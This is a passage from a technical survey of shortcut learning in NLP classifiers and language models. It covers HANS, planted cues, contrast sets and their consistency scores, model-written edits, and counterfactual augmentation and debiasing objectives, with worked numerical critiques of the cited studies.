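Unfamiliar constructions could account for part of the difference. HANS contains many passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", and adverbs of probability, as in "Probably the artists saw the authors". Both are rare in MultiNLI. A model may never have learned how "probably" affects entailment, and would then fail on such sentences even if it used overlap sensibly elsewhere. This problem is hard to avoid, because changing the label while keeping the overlap requires changing something else in the sentence.

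But unfamiliar constructions can't explain every error. "The judge called the lawyer" is a plain English sentence, yet BERT got every swapped pair of that kind wrong. Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain why a model that can't interpret a sentence would answer "entailment" rather than guess. Most likely, the model falls back on overlap.

The MultiNLI figures may also overstate the models' ability. A pair with 80% overlap can still contain a new word such as "not", which is itself a cue, and these pairs come from the same collection as the training data and share its artifacts. The HANS score is good evidence that the models use overlap as a default, but it exaggerates how often this causes mistakes on ordinary text.

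### Cues in the prompt

Large language models can learn a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models also learn shortcuts this way. Each prompt contained four examples, and the researchers added a cue to the end of those with one of the labels. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same cue to test texts with a different label, and accuracy fell. Adding the cue only to the prompt or only to the test texts made little difference, so the drop came from the link between cue and label.

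The models now look old, but the study is often relevant to claims about model size. The table shows average results for OPT, a family of language models, across four datasets of reviews and social media posts.

| Model | Accuracy without cue | Loss with word | Loss with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
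| OPT, 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| OPT, 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the cue was a word, the largest model lost about twice as much as any of the others, but the three smaller ones showed no steady trend. When it was a sentence, all the models lost nearly the same amount, and the largest got slightly more of the misleading texts right than the smallest. The researchers also tested two sizes of GPT-2 with the word. The larger lost 34 points on average and the smaller lost 1, but the smaller started at chance, so it had little accuracy to lose.

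One example can be enough to suggest a shortcut. In prompts with eight examples, a cue that appeared in only one lowered accuracy more than a cue that appeared in four. A Shakespearean style also lowered accuracy when used as the cue, so a cue doesn't have to be an odd string of characters.

### Subtler cues and larger models

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted seven kinds of cue in training data from Yelp business reviews, comments labelled with emotions (GoEmotions), and beer reviews. For the simplest cue, they added "honestly" to none of the one-star Yelp reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it. The table shows how many percentage points lower BERT's accuracy was on the reversed set.

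| Cue | Yelp | GoEmotions | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 27.0 | 71.2 | – |
| Any of 15 similar expressions | 18.7 | 40.8 | – |
| A country or a city | 26.9 | 57.8 | – |
| Formal or casual language | 19.3 | 58.8 | – |
| The style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 27.1 | 55.0 | – |
| A passage on aroma or on appearance | – | – | 12.4 |
| A matching opinion of the aroma | – | – | 21.7 |

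The beer task was to predict the rating for how the beer feels in the mouth, so the aroma should not have mattered. The countries and cities in the test sets had not occurred in training, so BERT must have used what it had learned about place names in pretraining to extend the shortcut to new ones.

These figures overstate the damage a cue does, because the gap between the two test sets includes the cue's gain on the set that keeps the pattern as well as its loss on the reversed set. The language model Llama 2 70B rewrote the texts to add the style cues, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed the correct rating of some middling reviews.

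They also trained three Llama models and reported macro F1, which averages performance over the labels. On Yelp, Llama 2 7B lost 3 to 6 points where BERT lost 20 to 33. But with the two authors' styles in GoEmotions, the Llama models lost 31 to 37 points, fairly close to BERT's 45. Size didn't reliably help, since Llama 2 13B lost more than the 7B model with all five cues on Yelp and less with the first three cues on GoEmotions. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a later question-answering experiment in which stronger planted correlations likewise lowered accuracy across model sizes.

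*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined how word overlap affects language models' internal representations. It used sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but means something else. The test was whether a model represented the original and the paraphrase as closer to each other than to the distractor. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, overlap caused errors at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. Models trained to represent similarity were nearly perfect when the distractor changed only a name or other entity, but did poorly when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

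These results measure distance, and a classifier trained on the same representations could still learn to give the wording little weight. But they suggest that wording remains easy to extract in current models, and Lovering and colleagues would expect a model to need more counterexamples in that case.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted classes of words, such as nouns, and measured how much of their accuracy above chance eight large language models kept. For example, a model that falls from 83% to 58% on a task where chance is 33% keeps half. Without nouns, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong classifiers. Size again made little difference on MultiNLI, where OLMo 3 kept 68% with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion. Grok 4.7, the only model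 that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, though its figures come from only 400 examples per task.

The models might have memorized MultiNLI during pretraining, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the test wrote the hypotheses. They followed MultiNLI's original instructions for 168 examples and had to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for another 148. Volunteers confirmed the labels. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight tested models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style examples than on the others. When they instead removed function words, such as "not", the advantage reversed.

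Memorisation can't explain that pattern. The two sets may differ in ways other than their cues, but the reversal makes it likely that the function words caused the pattern. As with partial-input tests, though, a model may rely on these words less when it has the whole sentence.

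## Contrast sets: how they are built, scored and read

HANS tests for suspected shortcuts with specially written sentences, some of which look little like ordinary text. To build a contrast set, an expert instead makes small edits to an ordinary test example, most of which change its correct label. The classifier passes only if it labels every version correctly. The expert doesn't have to know which cue the classifier relies on, because most cues remain after the edit.

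### Local decision boundaries

Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in their 2020 paper with a picture of points on a plane, where the true border between two labels winds. Biased data collection leaves gaps where a simple border would give the wrong label, so a model that has learned the simple border scores well on an ordinary test. Filling all the gaps is not feasible, so a contrast set fills only a small area around one test point, to check whether the model's border is correct there.

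For texts, they define a decision boundary as a division of all possible inputs into labels. In other words, it is the set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is the correct label of text x. This is the true boundary, which a model may or may not have learned. The local decision boundary around x is the part of that set close to x:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d measures the distance between two texts, and ε is the largest distance that counts as close. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from the local decision boundary, usually chosen so that y′ differs from y. A model is consistent on C(x) if it predicts the correct label for every text in the set, including the original. Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets on which the model is consistent.

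The definitions don't specify how to measure distance or choose the sample. Gardner and colleagues leave both to expert judgement, so in practice an edit is small if an expert thinks it is. This makes the method easy to apply to very different tasks, but it also makes the score depend on which edits the experts thought of.

### Making the edits

The experts first list the phenomena that the dataset is supposed to test. For a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, the list might include what each prepositional phrase attaches to. The experts then edit examples from the test set with the list in mind and record the new labels. The edits should test the original task more thoroughly without introducing new challenges.

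One film reviewer had high hopes for a film despite a bad newspaper review. The reviewer was "extremely tolerant", sat through the entire film and "felt quite sick by the end". The editors turned this negative review into a positive one by changing only "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy".

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's authors make the edits, because they know best what it should test and would find that hard to explain to crowd workers. For most of the datasets in their study, an edit took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. But three people spent about 70 hours editing and checking 588 film reviews, or roughly seven minutes per review.

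The editors should not watch a model's answers while they work, because they would drift towards edits that fool that particular model, and the set would be a weaker test of other models. Gardner and colleagues do allow editors to try a few edits on a model beforehand, to see which phenomena are worth the time. Ideally the authors would publish the contrast set with the dataset, before any models exist whose weaknesses could influence them. The 2020 sets don't meet this ideal, since the researchers made them for datasets already in use.

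### Why a small edit exposes a shortcut

If a classifier's output depends only on certain shallow features, an edit that leaves those features unchanged also leaves the output unchanged. When such an edit changes the correct label, the classifier gets exactly one of the two versions wrong. This is true whether or not the editor suspected that the classifier relied on those features.

The two invented classifiers from the first section show how large the effect can be. One uses only the final exclamation mark of a film review, and the other reads the text. If experts reverse the verdict of each review but leave the punctuation alone, the mark agrees with the label in only 10% of cases. The table assumes that the edits make the reviews no harder to read.

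| Classifier | Original reviews correct | Edited reviews correct | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation mark only | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Reading | 88% | 88% | 76% to 88% |

The ordinary test puts the wrong classifier two points ahead, while consistency puts it at least 76 points behind.

A collection of such pairs also partly meets the condition for datasets that Gardner's 2021 paper set. A word the editor leaves in place occurs once with each label, so it can't predict the label across the pairs.

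The guarantee doesn't cover the words the editor changes. In the review above, "happy" replaced "sick", and a classifier that only counts favourable and unfavourable words might well get both versions right. An edit to another film review changed a "promising" premise to a "perfect" one and replaced a complaint that the film "fails miserably" to connect with the audience. Edits like these can expose a classifier that relies on "Spielberg", but many of them will miss one that relies on "amazing". An editor would have to keep that word and reverse its effect, as in "an amazing waste of two hours".

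Contrast sets are nearly the opposite of adversarial examples. An adversarial example changes a text in a way that alters the model's answer but not the correct label, such as by adding a distracting sentence to a passage. It shows that the model responds to something irrelevant, whereas a failed contrast set usually shows that the model did not respond to a relevant change. A classifier that labels every text "positive" has no adversarial examples because its answer never changes, yet it fails every pair with opposite labels.

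Some researchers use "contrast set" more loosely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets* (2024) automatically replaced verbs, adjectives and adverbs in SNLI hypotheses with synonyms, which should leave the label unchanged. The accuracy of ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained model, fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. This tests whether a model tolerates rewording, so the result can't be compared with results from edits that change the label. Dictionary synonyms also often fit a sentence badly, which could explain part of the drop.

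### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested each dataset's contrast set with a model that was at or near the best at the time. They trained each model only on the original training data.

| Dataset | Task | Edited examples (sets) | Original score | Edited score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 488 (488) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
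| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument supports a claim | 217 (217) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 339 (70) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first | 401 (239) | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 947 (623) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Whether a sentence is true of two photos | 994 (479) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
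| Quoref | Questions about what a phrase refers to | 700 (415) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying causes and effects to a new situation | 974 (974) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| UD English | What a prepositional phrase attaches to | 150 (150) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | Plausible answers about time | 646 (646) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on DROP and Quoref, where an answer that partly overlaps the correct one gets partial credit. The models were mostly BERT, RoBERTa and systems built on similar pretrained models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

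All ten scores fell, by 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM and 25.7 on DROP. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the models had fitted artifacts in the datasets. But scores can also fall because the edited examples are harder, so the researchers took the tests themselves for four of the datasets. They answered at least 100 original examples from each dataset and one edited version of each example. No one answered examples they had written. The table compares the drops in score.

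| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Loss for people | Loss for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

Added difficulty explains almost none of the model's loss on IMDb, but it might explain nearly half on Quoref. The human loss of 6.8 points on Quoref could be partly chance, since it was measured on only about 100 questions, but some of the edits do make the questions harder. For example, one type of edit changes a question about a person's name to one about the name of that person's father.

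The human check also leaves out the three datasets on which the models lost most, DROP, MC-TACO and UD English. For DROP, a breakdown by type of edit gives some other evidence. The editors added reasoning steps to some questions, reversed the meaning of others (for example, by changing "shortest" to "longest"), and changed the order of events. If difficulty were the main cause, the model should have scored lowest on the questions with added steps. Instead, it scored 67.5 on those, 53.2 on the reversed questions and 47.3 on the reordered events. Questions about the order of events in DROP usually follow the order of the paragraph, a known artifact, and the model did worst on the edits that broke this pattern. The breakdown covers only 100 edits, and only 25 of them reordered events.

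BoolQ shows how much the experts' choices matter. Its questions are real Google searches, so the experts had no list of phenomena to work from. One passage explains that every US president since John Adams has lived in the White House, and the original question asks whether the president lives there. The edited question asks whether George Washington did. Answering it takes an extra step, because the reader has to know that Washington came before Adams. Easier edits would have produced a smaller drop. Nobody measured how well people answered the edited questions.

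### What the consistency score adds

When the two texts in a pair have opposite labels, a model that guesses at random and a model that gives both texts the same answer each get 50% of the texts right. The first model gets both texts right in 25% of pairs and the second in none, so the two differ in consistency but not in accuracy.

Larger sets are harder to pass. If a set contains k yes-or-no questions, a random guesser gets them all right with probability 1/2^k. BoolQ's sets contain almost six questions on average, counting the original, so a random guesser would pass fewer than 2% of average-sized sets. BoolQ's 59.0% therefore can't be compared directly with IMDb's 77.8%, which comes from sets of two.

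For pairs, the two accuracies limit how high or low consistency can be. Let a be the accuracy on the original texts, b the accuracy on the edited ones and c the consistency. A pair counts as correct only if the model labels both texts correctly, so c is at most the smaller of a and b. Consistency is lowest when the mistakes all fall in different pairs, so c is at least a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative.

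For IMDb, the lowest possible consistency is 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0%, but the reported figure is 77.8%. This is impossible if all three figures cover the same reviews, and rounding doesn't quite explain the gap. Gardner and colleagues don't say whether the 93.8% covers the 488 reviews they edited, so it may come from a slightly different set.

The conclusion hardly depends on this. The model failed 108 of the 488 pairs. It got the edited review wrong in 77 of these, so in the other 31 it got only the original wrong. If its accuracy on the originals was about 93.8%, it got about 30 of them wrong, so it got both reviews wrong in practically no pairs. If that accuracy was two points lower, it got both wrong in only about nine. In all the other failed pairs, it gave the same answer to two reviews with opposite verdicts.

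This result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because an accurate model rarely gets both halves of a pair wrong, even if its errors are unrelated. With these accuracies, unrelated errors would produce about five such pairs and a consistency of 79%, close to the reported figure. The better evidence is that the model made more than twice as many mistakes on the edited reviews as on the originals, while people did about equally well on both. Words left over from the original review probably biased the model's predictions towards the original label.

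Consistency is much more revealing for the parser. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser attached 97 of the 150 original phrases and 69 of the edited ones correctly, but it got both right in only 26 pairs. It therefore got exactly one right in 114 pairs and neither in ten. If its errors on the two versions had been unrelated, it would have got both right in about 45 pairs.

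The most likely reason is that the parser usually made the same attachment in both sentences. Gardner and colleagues suggest that it has a fixed preference for each sequence such as "demanded talks with", largely regardless of the words that follow. Their description of it as "almost always unable" to change its attachment is a slight overstatement, since the parser did so correctly in 26 pairs.

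An ordinary test would hardly have revealed this. A parser of the same design scored 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed newspaper text, because most attachments in ordinary sentences are easy and any particular three-word sequence is rare. The edited sentences were unusually hard even before editing, with the parser getting 64.7% of their attachments right, compared with 79% for prepositions in general. One person made all 150 edits, at 10 to 15 minutes each, and only a small fraction of the sentences in the test set could be edited this way.

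Passing a contrast set proves less than failing one, because the experts write only a few of the possible edits and a model that gets those right may fail on others. Gardner and colleagues therefore describe the consistency score as an upper limit on how well the model matches the true boundary near the original text. This is correct if matching means getting every nearby text right, since adding more edits can only reveal more failures. The score isn't an upper limit on average accuracy over nearby texts, which could be higher than accuracy on the experts' edits if the experts chose difficult ones.

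### Letting programs write the edits

Expert edits are slow to make, so researchers soon tried to automate them. Gardner and colleagues had warned that this would be difficult, because a program that can reliably change a text's correct label usually has to be able to do the task already. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (2020) generates contrast sets for natural language inference by grammatically transforming existing examples. For reading comprehension, other researchers wrote rules that replace the answer in a passage with another name. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) describes a case that is harder to automate, in which the system gets a question without a passage, so the edited question also needs an answer that is true in the real world.

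Large language models can now do many of these tasks, which weakens the original objection. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) took 500 SNLI test examples for each of the three labels and told Google's Gemini to make the smallest change that would switch each example to each of the other two labels. This gave 3,000 new examples. The researchers checked a random 10% by hand and were satisfied with the quality.

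Checking the labels is not enough, because the editing model may leave cues of its own. Earlier experiments found that classifiers can often label hypotheses written by a language model without seeing the premise. If Gemini usually produced contradictions by adding "not", a classifier that relies on "not" would get those examples right, and the shortcut would raise its score on a contrast set meant to expose it. Running a hypothesis-only classifier on the edited examples would be an easy way to check for such cues.

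*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) compares model-written contrast sets for IMDb with the original expert-written ones. It raises a similar concern, that the writing model's biases could affect the evaluation and any changes developers make in response. It suggests using a language model's edits to find roughly where a classifier fails, then having people write more examples of that kind.

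Another option is to have language models check the edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested this on restaurant reviews in which crowd workers had tried to change the opinion of the food or the service. Other workers had labelled every version, so the researchers knew which edits had failed. They gave two language models 529 pairs, deliberately including all 89 in which the opinion had not changed as intended.

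| | Edits that worked | Edits that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 440 | 89 |
| Accepted by the language models (about) | 220 | 14 |

The models rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all edits. But they also rejected half of the correct edits, partly for poor fluency or for other changes of meaning that the workers' labels didn't cover. When a program can write more edits, the lost ones are easy to replace, but rejecting them may still distort the set if the edits that are hard for the models to judge are also hard for a classifier.

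Wrong labels are especially misleading in a contrast set. If an edit was meant to make a review positive but didn't, a classifier that still calls the review negative is right, but its answer is scored as a failure to notice the change. A perfect classifier would get 94% on the accepted edits and 83% on the unfiltered ones. A drop of about ten points on automatically written edits may therefore show nothing about the classifier unless someone has measured the label error rate.

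### Large language models on the original sets

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) used the BoolQ and IMDb contrast sets to test whether models respond to changes in meaning. It used only edits that change the correct answer, which excluded some of the original BoolQ edits.

There don't seem to be any published scores on the original sets for models released in 2025 or 2026. The newest scores appear to be in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of tests based on the European Union's AI Act. The table gives accuracy on the edited examples for six of the models tested.

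| Model | BoolQ | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.0% | 54.5% |
| Yi 34B | 56.7% | 84.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.3% | 12.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo's 86.7% on BoolQ can't be compared directly with RoBERTa's 71.1% from 2020 because the two tests are different. In the newer one, the prompt contains the passage, the original question with its correct answer, and then the edited question, whose correct answer is always the opposite of the one shown. A model could get everything right by reversing the answer it has just seen, or everything wrong by repeating it. Mistral 7B's scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably often repeated the earlier answer or failed to give a usable one. The IMDb prompts likewise contain both versions of the review.

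The BoolQ scores are also all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that the test had only about 60 questions. The contrast sets have been public since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on them. GPT-4 Turbo's 98.5% on IMDb is strong evidence that it can tell the two versions of a review apart when given both together, but weaker evidence of how it would label each version by itself. Accuracy on the edited reviews alone also doesn't measure the model's consistency.

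### A contrast set for multiple-choice questions

Language models often choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone. To test whether this inflates their scores when they are also given the question, Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a contrast set in which two different questions share the same two options. For example, "the sun" is the right answer to one question and "the rain" to the other. A model that uses only the options and always picks the same one gets exactly one of the two questions right.

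Writing good wrong answers is difficult even for experts, so Balepur and Rudinger took all their questions and answer options from six existing collections that test common sense and science. They started with 7,611 questions. A program linked two questions if the right answer to each had nearly the same meaning as one of the other's wrong answers, so that "rain" could match "rainfall". The two right answers are therefore plausible options for both questions. The program then picked as many linked pairs as it could without using any question twice, which gave 820 questions. Three doctoral students compared 50 of them with questions whose options came from randomly paired questions, and all three found the linked options significantly more plausible.

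Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 models from the Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma and Yi families, giving them both the questions and the options. They used Kendall's tau to compare the models' rankings on the contrast set and the full collection. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.88 when the prompts contained five worked examples and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so the rankings ordered only about four pairs differently with five examples and three with ten.

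They conclude that the models' ranks don't come from shortcuts in the options. A model that relied on such shortcuts much more than the others would have dropped down the ranking. But the models could still use the shortcuts, since the ranking would stay the same if they all relied on them to a similar degree. This is hard to tell from their accuracies, because the contrast set has two options per question and the original questions have up to eight.

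The two questions in a pair also don't have to resemble each other, so the set tests for only one shortcut. A model could pass by using a single word in the question that is associated with "rain" and ignoring most of the rest.

### Newer models and one-word changes

The closest thing to a contrast test of 2025 models comes from programming. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and made single-word changes that should alter the solution, such as "max" to "min". They then ran each model's program on the original problem's tests to check whether it still solved that problem instead of the edited one.

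On average, 46% of the programs still passed, so Ismailov and Asanova report that the models adapted in only 54% of cases. The models were GPT-4.1, o4-mini-high, and two versions each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. They seem to have failed partly because the name of the function they had to write still described the original task, much like a shallow cue that an editor has left in place. When the researchers replaced the name with a neutral one, the share that still passed fell to 34%.

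The three models that reason before answering did no better. The abstract describes them as less sensitive to the changed words than the ordinary versions, but the difference was only 1.6 points and not statistically significant.

Neither percentage is a clean measure of how well the models noticed the change. A program can fail the old tests because it solves the new problem or because it is wrong, and the models failed 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit. A program can also pass the old tests because the task is still the same. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the words to change, in up to ten successive steps, and some of its changes could have left the task as it was or undone an earlier change, although Ismailov and Asanova stopped a series when it returned to wording already used. A stricter test would use a new set of tests for each changed problem, which would serve the same purpose as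 the new label in a contrast set.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had newer models edit the questions themselves. Each model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between the two steps, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. The standard errors are between 0.16 and 0.21, so none of the three is clearly better than chance, and the differences between them are weak evidence that one model is more consistent than another.

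A low score here doesn't necessarily mean the model used a shortcut. If the model mistakenly left a correct option in the question in the first step, it is right not to choose "none of the above" in the second. Mancoridis and Hitzig did not check the answers independently because they wanted to measure whether a model agrees with itself. In an expert-built contrast set, an independent check shows which of the two answers is wrong. Developers of safety filters also need this check when they pair a dangerous request with a harmless one in similar words.

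## Training experiments: removing the correlation or the model's use of it

Contrast sets test a classifier after training. Developers can also add edited examples to the training data, so that a shortcut predicts the label less reliably, or keep the data and change the training objective. Both kinds of experiment can measure how much accuracy a model loses by relying less on a cue while the correlation holds, and how much it gains once the correlation changes.

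### Training on edited copies

Counterfactually augmented data consists of training examples plus copies edited as little as possible to change their labels. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced two collections of this kind in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). According to *PairCFR* (2024), one has a single edited copy of each of 2,440 IMDb film reviews, and the other has four edited copies of each of 2,266 SNLI pairs. For each SNLI pair, annotators rewrote the premise to fit each of the other two labels, and did the same with the hypothesis.

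The table shows how accurate a classifier was on SNLI after training on different data.

| Training pairs | Original test pairs | Premise edited | Hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| 8,300, originals and edits together | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

In a training set of 8,300 pairs, including edited pairs lowered accuracy by 4 points on ordinary test pairs and raised it by 20 points on pairs with an edited premise. A classifier trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs was still ten points less accurate on pairs with an edited premise than the one trained with edits, but it was more accurate on pairs with an edited hypothesis.

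Editing the premise removes the correlation between hypothesis and label because it pairs the same hypothesis with every label. A network trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone got 69% of the test set right, but only 44% after Kaushik and colleagues retrained it on the originals and edits. Retrained on the edits alone, it did worse than always choosing the most common label. The retrained networks presumably had far fewer examples to learn from, so the edits may not explain the whole drop.

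The 20-point gain may also reflect the classifier learning how these annotators edit, because the edited test pairs came from the same process as the edited training pairs. A stricter test uses data that nobody edited for the purpose. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that models trained on the augmented data generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and that the augmentation could make them less robust to challenge examples. They concluded that standard crowdsourcing of edits does not seem to be an effective way to collect training data.

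Joshi and He offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021). They treat a text as a list of numbers, some for robust features and some for spurious ones, and an edit as a change to those numbers that moves the text across the boundary between two labels. An ideal edit changes only the robust features, so the spurious ones are no longer correlated with the label. Problems arise when several robust features indicate the label and the editors change only a few of them.

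Suppose reviewers express their verdicts both in adjectives and in remarks such as "I'd watch it again", and the editors change only the adjectives. The remark then occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, so the classifier learns to ignore a real sign of approval as if it were an irrelevant name like "Spielberg". Joshi and He point out that this can easily happen when crowd workers rely on simple patterns to make minimal edits.

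Larger edits might avoid the problem. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write copies that stay similar to the original but change more of it. Training on these copies improved sentiment classification on both similar reviews and data from other sources, and in some settings worked better than training on the human edits. This fits Joshi and He's explanation, though the copies may have helped for other reasons, such as their greater variety.

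### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner and colleagues (2021) worked out when a set of edited texts has no correlations between single words and labels. Their proposition uses two rates for each word i. Among the edited texts that contain the word, s_i is the share whose label changed during editing, and e_i is the share in which the editor added the word.

The simplest case is a word that the editors always leave in place, so that e_i = 0. If p is the positive share among texts with that word before editing, the share afterwards is

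p′ = p(1 − s_i) + (1 − p)s_i.

Suppose that 70 of 100 reviews containing "amazing" are positive. If every edit reverses the verdict, only 30 of the edited reviews are positive, so the word is now as strongly associated with negative reviews as it was with positive ones. If half of the edits reverse the verdict, 35 of the 70 positive reviews stay positive and 15 of the 30 negative ones become positive, for a total of 50 positive reviews.

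In general, the skew disappears only if there was none to begin with, if s_i is 1/2, or if e_i is 1. The last condition would require editors to add each word to every text that lacked it, which makes no sense for language. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend edits that change the label about half the time.

That advice suits training on the edited texts alone. Counterfactually augmented data also includes the originals. If every label is reversed, the 70 positive originals and 30 positive edits make 100 out of 200, an even split. Reversing half the labels gives 120 out of 200, or 60%. A developer who trains on both versions should therefore prefer to reverse every label, despite the proposition's warning, at least for words that the editors leave alone.

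Gardner and colleagues measured s_i in two of the 2020 contrast sets. For BoolQ, the median across words was 0.429, which would reduce a 70% skew to about 53%. Many words in the original questions were associated with "yes", but almost none in the edited questions differed significantly from an even split. This result is weaker than it looks, because with only 339 edited questions the test can detect only large skews. For IMDb, the median was 1.00 because every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews looked as skewed as the originals.

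The proposition also makes the very strong assumptions that words occur independently of one another and that an editor's choice of which words to change is independent of whether the label changes. Gardner and colleagues admit that no human edits of real text will meet these conditions. For example, editors could reverse exactly half of the labels, but always by adding "terrible" to a positive review. The rate would be right, but "terrible" would become a new artifact. Gardner and colleagues therefore offer the result as a guideline and advise dataset builders to keep checking the word statistics as the edits come in.

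### Discarding the easy examples

Developers can also remove correlations by leaving examples out. Dataset Cartography, a method that Swayamdipta and colleagues published in 2020, sorts training examples by how a model's confidence in the correct label changes during training. Models trained only on the "ambiguous" examples, those for which this confidence fluctuates a lot, generalised better than models trained on the full dataset.

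Gardner and colleagues ran their word test on SNLI's ambiguous examples, after balancing the labels, and on a random sample of the same size. The test flagged far fewer words in the ambiguous set, among both slightly and heavily skewed words. Because the two sets were the same size, the difference isn't due to having less data. The result suggests that the filter helps by removing word correlations, but can't prove it, because ambiguous examples are probably harder in other ways too.

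Filtering also removes a whole example because of one feature. A strict filter could remove nearly every SNLI example with "nobody", and the model would then never learn how the word affects a sentence's meaning.

### Changing what training rewards

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), where ℓ is the loss for the output f(x_i) and the label y_i. Several methods replace this average with an objective that the model can't lower as easily by relying on a cue.

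A product of experts combines the main model with a second model that sees only the cue. For natural language inference, the second model could be a hypothesis-only classifier. If p(y | x) is the main model's probability for label y and b(y | x) is the cue model's, the combined probability is

p̂(y | x) = p(y | x) b(y | x) / Σ p(y′ | x) b(y′ | x),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Training minimises the loss of the combination, and afterwards the developers discard b and use p alone.

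This discourages the main model from learning the cue because the main model learns mostly from the examples that the cue model gets wrong. Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", and the cue model gives contradiction a probability of 90% and the other two labels 5% each. The main model is untrained and gives each label a probability of one third. If the correct label is contradiction, training pushes up the main model's score for it with a strength of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, compared with 0.67 if there were no cue model. If the correct label is entailment, the strength is 0.95.

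In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer tested several ways of combining the two models. They were interested in cues that a model can't ignore because the task depends on them, and they wanted to keep using existing datasets instead of collecting new ones. The method requires developers to know the cue well enough to model it.

Worst-group training divides the training examples into groups and minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

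minimise over f: max over groups g of the average of ℓ(f(x), y) in g.

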